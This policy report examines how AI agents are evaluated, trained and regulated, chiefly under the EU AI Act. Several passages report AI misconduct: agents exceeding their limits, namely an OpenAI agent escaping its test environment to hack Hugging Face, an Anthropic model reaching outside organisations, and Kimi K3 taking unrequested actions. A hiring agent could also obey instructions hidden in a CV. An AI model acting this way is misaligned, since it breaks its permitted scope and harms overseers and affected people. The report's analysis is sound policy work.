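The most detailed rules are in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". The developer in the compute example would therefore have no duties under this chapter unless the Commission designated its model as posing systemic risk.

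Measure 3.2 requires developers to evaluate their models. Appendix 3.2, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires them to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". These methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it. Examples include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training) and longer running times.

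So a developer cannot test a model only in a bare loop if its customers will use Claude Code. It also cannot assume that attackers are amateurs if state-backed hackers would want the model. The developer still has to decide what counts as state of the art, and the results for CORE-Agent show how hard that is. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several scaffolds, because scaffolds agree on which models are best much more on some benchmarks than on others.

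When assessing dangerous abilities, testers should use the best result any scaffold achieves on each task rather than the average, because an attacker can also try several scaffolds. Nadgir and colleagues found that, for both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, each of the 39 tasks was solved by at least one scaffold, although no single scaffold solved them all.

The Code also requires developers to leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. It does not give a number for this margin. Developers must also monitor a model after release and update their assessment if its abilities or uses change materially, for example because it gains new tools. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template for companies that want to comply with the Code, has separate sections on safety margins and on reassessment after material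 changes.

American state laws are less specific. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. It does not specify which scaffolds to use. New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that went further, calling for developers to test whether a model could become more dangerous when combined with other software. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

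Companies have made some commitments of their own. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy called for a new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure these improvements. METR also looked six months ahead when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by extending the trend in time horizons. That trend includes progress from new models as well as new scaffolds, so using it to allow for better scaffolds alone is cautious.

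### The case for assuming better scaffolds

The best reason to assume better scaffolds is that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. The assessment before release is therefore the developer's last chance to account for dangerous scaffolds that may appear later.

Scaffolds also cost less to build than models. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that few organisations can afford to train an advanced model, but many can improve one afterwards. A developer's testers may have a few weeks before a release to try different scaffolds, while outsiders have years. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises the AI Act for tacitly assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is unlikely if anybody can change the scaffold.

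### The case against

One objection to requiring safety assessments to assume better scaffolds is that a strict enough regulator could block any model, because nobody can prove that a better scaffold will never exist.

This is a good argument against assuming open-ended improvement in scaffolds, but it does not justify assuming none. A scaffold can't make up for everything a model lacks, as the weakest model in the Vals AI tests showed. If a model fails every part of a hacking task in several good scaffolds, the tester has some reason to think that a better one won't help. If it completes each part separately but fails to combine them, a better scaffold could well enable it to complete the whole task.

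A second objection is that it seems unfair to hold a model's developer responsible for failing to predict a scaffold that a stranger publishes two years after the model's release and criminals then use with it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, accept that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification. They still expect that the law will have to make original developers reduce the risks from modification, because rules that ignore those risks would be easy to undermine.

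The two positions are compatible if the law separates the precautions a developer must take from the outcomes it is blamed for. A regulator can require a developer to allow for ordinary improvements in scaffolds without holding it responsible for every extraordinary one. Developers are also often well placed to estimate the likely improvement because, as the leaderboard's team noted, they can train models to work well with their own scaffolds, which outsiders usually cannot do.

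### Four ways to write the rule

Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks with the best scaffold its testers could find, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 50%.

The simplest rule would require testing with the best current scaffold, and this model would pass. Regulators could check compliance by running the same scaffolds themselves. The rule would also have caught the largest errors in the experiments above, which came from using a scaffold that did not suit the model. But the test result would go out of date as scaffolds improved.

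With a **fixed margin**, the developer would add a set number of points to the model's score before comparing it with the limit. Davidson and colleagues suggested a similar "safety buffer", in which protections start before a model reaches the dangerous level. With a margin of 10 points, about what AISI gained in two weeks, the adjusted score is 40% and the model passes. With a margin of 28 points, Starace's largest gap, the adjusted score is 58% and the model fails.

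The smaller number is more defensible because it measures AISI's improvement over its previous best scaffold, while Starace's figure is the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. But it comes from one model and one set of tasks. Any single margin would be too strict for some models and too lax for others, and developers would keep disputing it. Still, a margin would apply before release, when the developer can still change its mind.

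**Retest triggers** replace a guess about future scaffolds with a later measurement. The developer might have to repeat its tests every six months, whenever it raises the limit on running time, or when somebody publishes a scaffold that adds 10 points to a similar model's score. This need not be expensive. AISI's long runs cost about $10 each on average, so 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000, plus the testers' time. It is hard to decide which of the many new scaffolds are worth testing, and a secret scaffold will not trigger a retest.

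A **continuing duty** would go further and require the developer to monitor how people use its model and respond to new risks for as long as it offers the model. A company that sells access can do this, but a developer that has published its weights sees almost none of this use. It can read public forums, test new scaffolds and publish warnings, but it cannot make anyone stop using the model.

For models that stay on the developer's servers, it is probably enough to test with the best current scaffold and retest when set triggers occur, provided the developer will restrict access after a bad result. For published weights, a retest may reveal a danger too late to contain it. It makes more sense to add a safety margin for better scaffolds before release, even though its size will be partly guesswork. The margin should be larger for models that already complete most of the separate steps of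 a dangerous task.

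## When models are trained to act as agents

The scaffold that sent the café its invoice reminder can run almost any language model, but the agent's performance depends heavily on how the model was trained. Many developers now train their models on long tasks with tools, sometimes inside the same scaffold that customers will use. Much of the agent's skill is therefore already in the model's weights before anyone writes the loop that runs it as an agent.

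### How developers train a model to use tools

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing and code. Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. This data contained few examples of agents at work, so Moonshot made its own. The model's technical report calls planning, multi-step reasoning and tool use "rare in natural data" (Kimi, 2025).

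The team collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and generated over 20,000 artificial ones, for areas such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents, each with different instructions and tools, and gave them tasks with written criteria for success. Language models played the users, and a simulator returned the results of tool calls, including some failures. Another model judged each attempt against the criteria. The team kept only the successful transcripts and trained Kimi K2 to imitate them.

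The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights based on the results. For programming tasks, Kimi took problem reports and proposed fixes from GitHub and set up sandboxes, isolated computing environments where mistakes do no harm. Automated tests checked whether the model's code changes worked. The system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

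A common form of reinforcement learning gives the model several attempts at a task and compares each one with the group's average:

```
advantage = reward for this attempt - average reward for the group
```

Suppose a passing attempt scores 1, a failing attempt scores 0, and one of four attempts passes. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The training software makes the outputs in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all four attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the comparison does not change the model.

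The reward depends on the finished work, but training adjusts the model's behavior at every step that led to it, so nobody has to label the steps where the model made a good plan or noticed a mistake.

### Training inside the product

Cursor, which sells a coding agent, trained a model for its own scaffold. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with the published weights of Kimi K2.5, a later version of Kimi K2, and trained them further on code. It then used reinforcement learning in the same scaffold customers use, with equivalent tools for editing files, running commands and searching the web. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, the computing platform for this training runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes.

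This kind of training doesn't require a special scaffold. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system that runs an unmodified coding scaffold in a fresh sandbox for each attempt. A relay between the scaffold and the model records every call, and a checking program grades the result. The training software uses the records and grades to update the model's weights, and the next round of attempts uses the new weights.

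Smaller groups can do this too. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) presents an open framework for training models inside existing scaffolds, and the models trained with it beat open models of similar size on nearly all the benchmarks tested. So a developer that publishes a model with little agentic training cannot assume that others will not add more.

### What moves into the weights

Memory is a good example. A long job can produce more text than a model can take in at once, and a scaffold can handle this by prompting the model for a summary and continuing from it. Cursor made summarising part of the training task and applied the final reward to the summaries as well as the actions, so training discouraged summaries that lost important details. This led to fewer errors than a separate summarising prompt and used far fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes training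 the model to use a similar process, called "compaction".

Cursor also trained Composer 2 to judge how much work a task deserves, by subtracting a penalty for effort from the reward:

```
penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 - q) - 1) / (k(1 - q))
```

Here x combines the amount of text, the number of tool calls and the number of rounds, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 3 to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, while raising it from 99 to 104 adds only about 0.5. The model therefore learns to finish easy jobs quickly without giving up early on hard ones. A scaffold can still impose a limit of 20 rounds, but it no longer has to determine when most tasks end.

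Models are also being trained to plan and to recover from errors. Cursor penalised the model for making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The simulated tools used to train Kimi K2 sometimes failed, so successful transcripts could include ways around a failure. Kimi (2026) introduced a system for Kimi K2.5 that divides a complex task into parts and works on them in parallel, which programmers often use the scaffold to do.

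Training can also give a model habits that its users don't want. Composer 2 sometimes began using only the command line, or leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, during training. Cursor occasionally added rewards to correct such behaviour. Kimi warns of "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Because its training emphasised long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous.

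In the invoice example, a model like this might find two unpaid October invoices and send reminders for both, although the owner mentioned only one. Reading the scaffold's code would not show why.

### What has to stay outside

Training can teach a model to write tool calls well, but it cannot enable the model to run them. Training also cannot make a login valid. A model might output a password from its training data, but a program would have to submit it, and the account's owner could change it.

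A developer can train a model to ask permission before it sends money, but training only makes this more likely, and the model may not ask when a request is unusual. A bank that rejects all payments above €100 will reject them whatever the model outputs.

Better training makes each permission more consequential. A weak model with a command line and the firm's email password may get stuck after two steps, while a strong one may work for hours. Upgrading the model therefore changes what the agent can do, perhaps by a lot, even if the deployer changes no settings.

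Training also makes some models depend on the scaffold. Kimi K3 was trained to receive all its earlier reasoning with each new call, and its developer warns that output quality may become "highly unstable" if the scaffold leaves that reasoning out.

### When a minimal scaffold is enough

If training moves skill into the weights, elaborate scaffolds should add less to strong models. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé tested this on 30 machine-learning competitions. They compared scaffolds running the same model, and gave every scaffold the same hardware and 24 hours per attempt. Their own minimal scaffold, Malena, runs one long session with a command line, access to files and a few small aids, such as a tool for checking the remaining time. Whenever the model stops, Malena prompts it to continue. The other four scaffolds added components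 such as search trees and teams of agents.

With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best rival. No rival did significantly better with any of the strongest models. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate scaffolds had a higher average score, but the difference was within the margin of error. Despite its simplicity, Malena sometimes cost more to run. It kept resending its growing history, so a run with GLM 5.2 cost about $12 in model use, compared with $2 for one of its rivals.

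The biggest improvement in the study came from giving the model a command line and access to files. Without them, it had to write a complete program from a description of the data, then wait for the scaffold to run it and return any error message. So the most valuable thing the scaffold provided was the ability to run commands, which training cannot build into the model's weights.

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training for coding agents "substitutes for the scaffolding" that people design by hand. This is plausible, but they did not compare one model before and after such training, and their strong and weak models differ in many other ways. They also acknowledge that they may have tuned Malena more carefully than the alternatives. Still, Moonshot's own results are consistent with this suggestion. Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on the coding test DeepSWE in the company's scaffold and 67.3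 in mini-SWE-agent.

The results differ for a weak model. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained the small Qwen3-8B on attempts from four scaffolds. Its average success rate ranged from 2.1% in the worst scaffold to 9.3% in the best. Reinforcement learning added less than one percentage point, too little to rule out chance, and produced no significant gain in a fifth scaffold not used in training.

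A model that fails at least nine tasks in ten is a poor guide to what leading models can do. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that skills learned in one scaffold will carry over to another. Some developers train models to work across scaffolds. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists "scaffold generalization" among the aims of the model's reinforcement learning, and Moonshot varied the scaffold while training Kimi K3.

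### Could a model learn all this from ordinary text?

A sceptic might say that agentic training is irrelevant, because a model that reasons well can work out how to use tools. In the ReAct experiments of 2022, researchers got a language model to take useful actions by prompting it. Ordinary text also contains many descriptions of people carrying out tasks, including the public GitHub records that Moonshot used, which describe problems and how somebody fixed them.

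*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) offers some support for this view. Its method turns ordinary text into examples of tool use over many rounds, and models trained on those examples improved significantly on benchmarks. The result shows that ordinary text contains useful material for agentic training, but the researchers still had to extract that material and train models on it, so the result doesn't show that a model would pick up the skill without that training.

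A related argument is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do, but Cursor's results suggest that Composer 2 also learned to solve some new problems. Cursor measured both the average success rate and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and both rose with training. If training had only made existing solutions more reliable, the second figure should have stayed roughly flat.

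Even if the sceptic is right about where the ability comes from, reliability matters a great deal in practice. A model that completes a task in 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so in a sense it "can" do the task. If training raises the rate to 60%, the ability may not be new, but a nearly useless model has become one a firm might try. A regulator should care about that difference, while accepting that a model with no agentic training may still make a capable agent.

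### Three ways to draw the line

A law that covers only agent software doesn't cover the skill at acting as an agent that a model gains in training, which is stored in its weights. If a law favours tool models, it has to specify whether a model trained on tool calls still counts as a tool model.

Whether the definition covers a model trained to act as an agent depends on whether it is based on the developer's purpose or the uses the licence permits. Moonshot built Kimi K2 to do more than answer requests, but a licence could limit its use to answering them.

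| Model | Intended purpose | Training method | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 as published | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| The same weights, licensed only for answering questions | Tool | Agent | Agent |
| Toolformer, the small tool-using model | Tool | Agent | Probably tool |
| A hypothetical model trained without tool calls that works well in a loop | Tool | Tool | Agent |

Intended purpose is the easiest test to apply, since a regulator can read the developer's advertisements and documentation. The title of Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, for example, includes the words "Open Agentic Intelligence". Advertising a model as an agent is good evidence that the developer intends it to be one. But a developer that wanted to avoid the rules could describe the same weights as a question-answering model, so the absence of such advertising is poor evidence that a model isn't meant to be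 an agent.

A definition based on training method is harder to evade by rewording a web page. But it would also cover Toolformer, which is not dangerous, and miss the hypothetical model in the last row. Limiting the definition to training after pretraining would leave another gap, because Kwaipilot (2025), a team at Kuaishou, included synthetic agent transcripts in an intermediate stage of training, before the usual fine-tuning.

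Checking compliance would be difficult too. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the developers of several leading models, including Kimi K2, rely on artificial data for agentic training but don't release it or describe in detail how they made it. A regulator would need access to company records, and even those would not cover later training by somebody else, such as Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5.

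Measured ability comes closest to what people worry about. A regulator could run the model in several scaffolds, with a command line and simulated accounts, and see which tasks it completes. The result would depend partly on the scaffolds, and with any pass mark, the regulator would treat two nearly identical models differently if they scored on either side of it. A success rate also doesn't show whether a model takes steps nobody requested, as Kimi K3 may do, so the tests would have to record such steps separately.

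These problems are more manageable than the others. It would make sense for regulators to decide a model's status by its measured ability, and to use agentic training as a trigger for testing. A developer knows whether it has trained a model on tool calls, and can tell the regulator before release. Regulators should also be able to test a model that hasn't had such training if other evidence suggests it would work well as an agent. Anyone who substantially retrains a model would need to repeat the tests.

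### The EU's partial answer

The EU AI Act already relies more on a model's abilities than on how it was trained. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example. Kimi K2 easily fits this description, but so would a strong model trained without any tool calls.

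Kimi K2 probably falls below the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations for presumed systemic risk. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter (each weight the model uses for a given token) for every token of training text. Kimi K2 has about 32 billion active parameters, so its pretraining took roughly:

```
6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations
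```

That is less than a third of the threshold. Later training also counts, but it would have to use more than twice as much compute as pretraining to bring the total up to the threshold. A developer can therefore train a model specifically to act as an agent, publish the weights, and probably stay outside the presumption.

The Commission could still designate such a model under Article 51(1)(b), using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including its adaptability to new tasks, "its level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" that also considers factors such as the training data and the number of users. Training on tool calls isn't a criterion by itself, but the autonomy that results from it can count towards designation.

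A model can be designated only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Designation also does not settle whether a model is a tool or an agent. The European Commission notes that the Act has no legal definition of "AI agent" and describes its own thinking on the subject as preliminary.

The reference to tools is also awkward, because a model has access only to the tools that a scaffold provides. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the Commission can at least look at the tools the developer offers with it. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can connect the model to other tools, so an assessment under point (e) would need to consider which tools the model can use well, not only those it came with.

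## Who is responsible for an agent under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems, the products that people use. A firm that connects a model to new tools creates an AI system. An agent usually involves both a model and a system, so the company that trained the model and the company that sells the finished agent have different duties.

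Suppose a model developer hosts a general-purpose model on its own servers and sells access to it. A small software firm, the integrator, takes an open-source agent framework, connects it to the model and an email account, and writes instructions for screening job applicants. It sells the resulting agent under its own name to a hotel chain, which gets 800 applications for 20 jobs. The agent reads and scores each application, then emails the applicant a rejection or an invitation to an interview.

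### Two sets of rules and three roles

Under the Act, the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the integrator is the provider of an AI system, and the hotel chain is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. One company can have several roles. If the model developer sold its own hiring agent, it would be the provider of both the model and the system.

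A model can fall under the Act even if its weights are private. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that a model also reaches the EU market when someone sells a system that uses it, including through online access. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, including an integrator in Toronto.

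*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act deliberately leaves "agent" undefined, because a definition tied to one way of building software would soon need updating. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The hiring agent easily fits this definition because it sends emails without asking anyone, works out from each application what to write, and affects real people with its emails. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so an agent with no memory still qualifies.

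A model alone is not an AI system because it lacks other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission reasons that an agent usually has some interface and therefore counts as a system. By that logic, even a 60-line scaffold probably turns a model into an AI system.

### Why screening applicants makes the agent high-risk

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety-critical parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others because their intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The list includes recruitment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

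According to Nannini and colleagues, whether an agent is high-risk depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. The design of its scaffold matters little. The agent that sent the café its invoice reminder is not high-risk, even if it uses the same framework and the same kind of email access as the hiring agent. It could become high-risk if the firm also used it to judge whether private customers were creditworthy.

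The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would still classify the integrator's system as high-risk if a recruiter made the final decision. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that human involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change the system's purpose.

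Splitting the product into one program that scores applicants and another that sends the emails probably won't work either. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), another law firm's briefing, quotes a passage in the draft under which regulators would assess "split architectures" as a whole. The firm adds that nobody has clearly explained where one AI system ends and the next begins. This is a problem for agents, which may connect to dozens of other programs.

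Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring every applicant is almost certainly profiling. An agent that only converted CVs into a standard format would have a much better case for exemption.

### What each party must do, and when

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act that July to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, including hiring agents, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

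| Party | Duties that already apply | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (model provider) | Document the model and tell integrators what it can and cannot do; if it poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk | Agree in writing what information and technical help the integrator will get |
| Integrator (system provider) | Make sure applicants know they are dealing with AI; mark generated text so that software can detect it | Manage risks; document and test the agent; make it keep logs; design it for human oversight; assess it before sale; monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents |
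| Hotel chain (deployer) | Support its staff's understanding of AI | Follow the integrator's instructions; assign competent people to oversee the agent; monitor it; keep its logs for at least six months; tell applicants and staff that it is in use |

The integrator has the most duties, although it may be the smallest of the three companies. For a hiring agent, it also assesses the system before sale, without an outside examiner. The usual maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the lower figure applies, so an integrator with turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.

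The duty to mark generated text has several limits. Integrators that were already selling their systems before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission has set out an exception for texts of 200 tokens or fewer. Many rejection emails are probably that short. Model developers have no direct duty to mark text unless they also provide the system, but integrators are asking them to build marking into their models.

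Under the European Union's amended rules, an agent already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. An integrator that starts selling its hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as it makes no such change. Developers of hosted models often release new versions, so it will matter a great deal whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

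Applicants have some protection in the meantime. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, among the rules that apply to agents used in hiring. The article, in force since 2018, restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and that software makes entirely by itself.

### Why a scaffold does not create a new model provider

The integrator has made the model much more useful for hiring, so it might seem to have created a new model. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when this happens. As CMS explains, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines offer a rule of thumb based on training compute:

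```
new provider if   compute used for the modification
                  ---------------------------------  >  1/3
                  compute used for the original model
```

Kimi K2 took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to pretrain, so the threshold for a modifier is about 10<sup>24</sup>. If the integrator fine-tuned that model on 50,000 old job applications of 2,000 tokens each, the training would take about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, at an estimated six per active parameter per token. That is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Writing a scaffold uses no training compute, so it can never cross the threshold.

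Integrators often don't know how much compute went into a hosted model. In that case, they can use a threshold of a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the figure at which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose, or a third of 10<sup>25</sup> if the original model poses systemic risk. Fine-tuning the hiring model would take far less compute than either. Even a modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the new training data.

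This is sensible for most integrators, who cannot document training that somebody else did. But like the Act's threshold for systemic risk, it does not account for gains from scaffolds, which can nearly double a model's test score. The compute figure is only a rule of thumb, so one could argue that such a jump is a significant change in capabilities, but the guidelines concern changes to the model itself.

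The scaffold is therefore regulated mainly under the rules for AI systems, which are demanding only for high-risk uses. Someone might build a scaffold that makes a hosted model much better at breaking into computer networks. Hacking is not on Annex III's list of high-risk uses, so this specialised agent would probably not be high-risk, and its builder would not be a model provider. Criminal law would still cover break-ins, but the model developer would bear almost all of the AI Act's duty to anticipate the danger.

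### When the customer becomes the provider

The integrator is the provider of the hiring agent because it built the agent and sells it under its own name. Article 25(1) can move that role to another company, such as the hotel chain, in three situations:

- The hotel chain puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk agent that is already on the market. A contract can still assign the duties to someone else.
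- It substantially modifies a high-risk agent, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of an agent that was not high-risk, so that the agent becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system complies with the rules. Changes to a scaffold can qualify. If the integrator assessed the agent on the assumption that a recruiter approves every rejection, and the hotel chain switches off that approval step, the chain may become the provider. It would then be responsible for all the provider duties, even though changing that setting would not matter under the rules for models.

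Changing the intended purpose may prove more common. Suppose the hotel chain never buys a hiring agent. It already has a general office agent from another vendor, which handles email and calendars, and a manager sets it up to rank applicants. Who is responsible then depends largely on how the vendor describes its product.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system is high-risk if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The vendor must describe the limits clearly in all its materials. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertisements promote them.

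When someone else converts a vendor's system into a high-risk one, the vendor stops being the provider of that particular system, but Article 25(2) requires it to help the new provider. The Omnibus spelled out that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It also made failure to help punishable by a fine. The duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

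| How the vendor describes its agent | Likely provider when the hotel chain uses it for hiring | Must the vendor help the hotel chain comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any office task, with no exclusions | The vendor | The vendor must comply itself |
| Terms exclude hiring, but advertisements show the agent ranking CVs | The vendor | The vendor must comply itself |
| For arranging meetings only, with nothing about conversion | The hotel chain | Yes |
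| Suitable for office tasks, with high-risk uses clearly excluded everywhere | The hotel chain | Probably not |

The last row is a problem because a vendor of general-purpose agents has to exclude high-risk uses to avoid the high-risk rules, and the same exclusion will probably release it from the duty to help. The hotel chain would then have to document and assess software it did not write, with little information from the vendor. It would probably have to stop using the agent for hiring, which may be what the lawmakers wanted. But a manager who asks an AI office assistant to rank some CVs is unlikely to know what Article 25 says.

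It is also unclear whether typing such a request is enough to change a system's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with examples. Its guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft in September 2026, according to Slaughter and May. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not bind the courts. The Omnibus also postponed Article 25, so none of these transfers can happen before December 2027.

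If AI is a safety component of a regulated product and is sold under the product manufacturer's name, Article 25(3) makes the manufacturer the provider. A company that sells an insulin pump with an agent controlling the dose would be responsible for the agent, even if a software firm wrote it. Different rules will mostly apply to factory robots, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a group of products that the EU regulates through their own safety laws.

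### Do these rules suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents, but doubt that rules based on stable risks and clearly separated roles will work well for agents.

In an experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. The model could do each part of the job, but it failed because of what happened over weeks of dealing with real people, which a test before release could easily miss.

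Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Gardhouse and colleagues think accuracy suits software whose tasks have known right answers, such as image labelling, much better than it suits agents. The integrator cannot count the hiring agent's mistakes, for example, because nobody knows which of the 780 rejected applicants would have made good receptionists. An applicant could also hide instructions to the agent in a CV, much as employees talked Claude into discounts.

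This criticism of rules that focus on "artifacts", meaning separate models and systems, is a little too strong, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose and requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. But the main assessment still happens before any customer uses the agent.

They also object that responsibility is divided among too many companies. If the hiring agent rejects everyone with a gap in their work history, the cause could be the model's training, the integrator's instructions or the hotel chain's description of an ideal candidate. The model developer knows the most about the model but has never seen this scaffold, while the hotel chain sees the rejections but knows almost nothing about the training. The Act relies on these companies to pass information to one another, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt this is enough.

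The Act at least makes one company, the system provider, responsible for the whole agent, which is better for a rejected applicant than having three companies blame each other. But that company may be a small firm that cannot inspect the model its product depends on. Some problems, such as a model repeating private information from its training data, are also much easier for the model developer to fix.

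Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators check on agents too rarely and have too few ways to intervene while one is running. For example, a hiring agent could reject all 780 applicants for a job overnight, and the authority responsible for it might hear about a problem months later, if somebody complained.

The European Commission replies that the Act's definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for AI systems and models apply to them. This responds well to the claim that agents fall outside the law, but it does not address Gardhouse and colleagues' doubt that the rules will work. The Commission also says it may develop further strategies if needed, and it has invited bids for work on testing the safety and security of agents.

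Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the Act's general approach, but they think a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways the provider cannot trace. They advise providers to begin with a complete list of what the agent does, which data and systems it touches, and whom it affects. That list would be fairly short for the hiring agent, but it might be impossible to finish for a general office agent with access to a whole company's accounts.

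### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

The AI Office's power over agents depends on who built them. With some exceptions, the European Union gave the AI Office sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the model. If the model developer also sold the hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise the agent. In the case described here, the AI Office supervises the model developer, while national authorities supervise the integrator and the hotel chain. An investigation into the rejected applicants could therefore need at least two authorities, and more if the integrator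 and the hotel chain are in different countries.

The AI Office is also small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus calls for "adequate resources" but does not set a number.

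The office began with information requests, which the Commission had sent to more than 30 AI companies by late August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By then, several companies' models had broken into outside computer systems. In September, a Commission spokesman told AI companies to fix their own problems and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

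In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two of these incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

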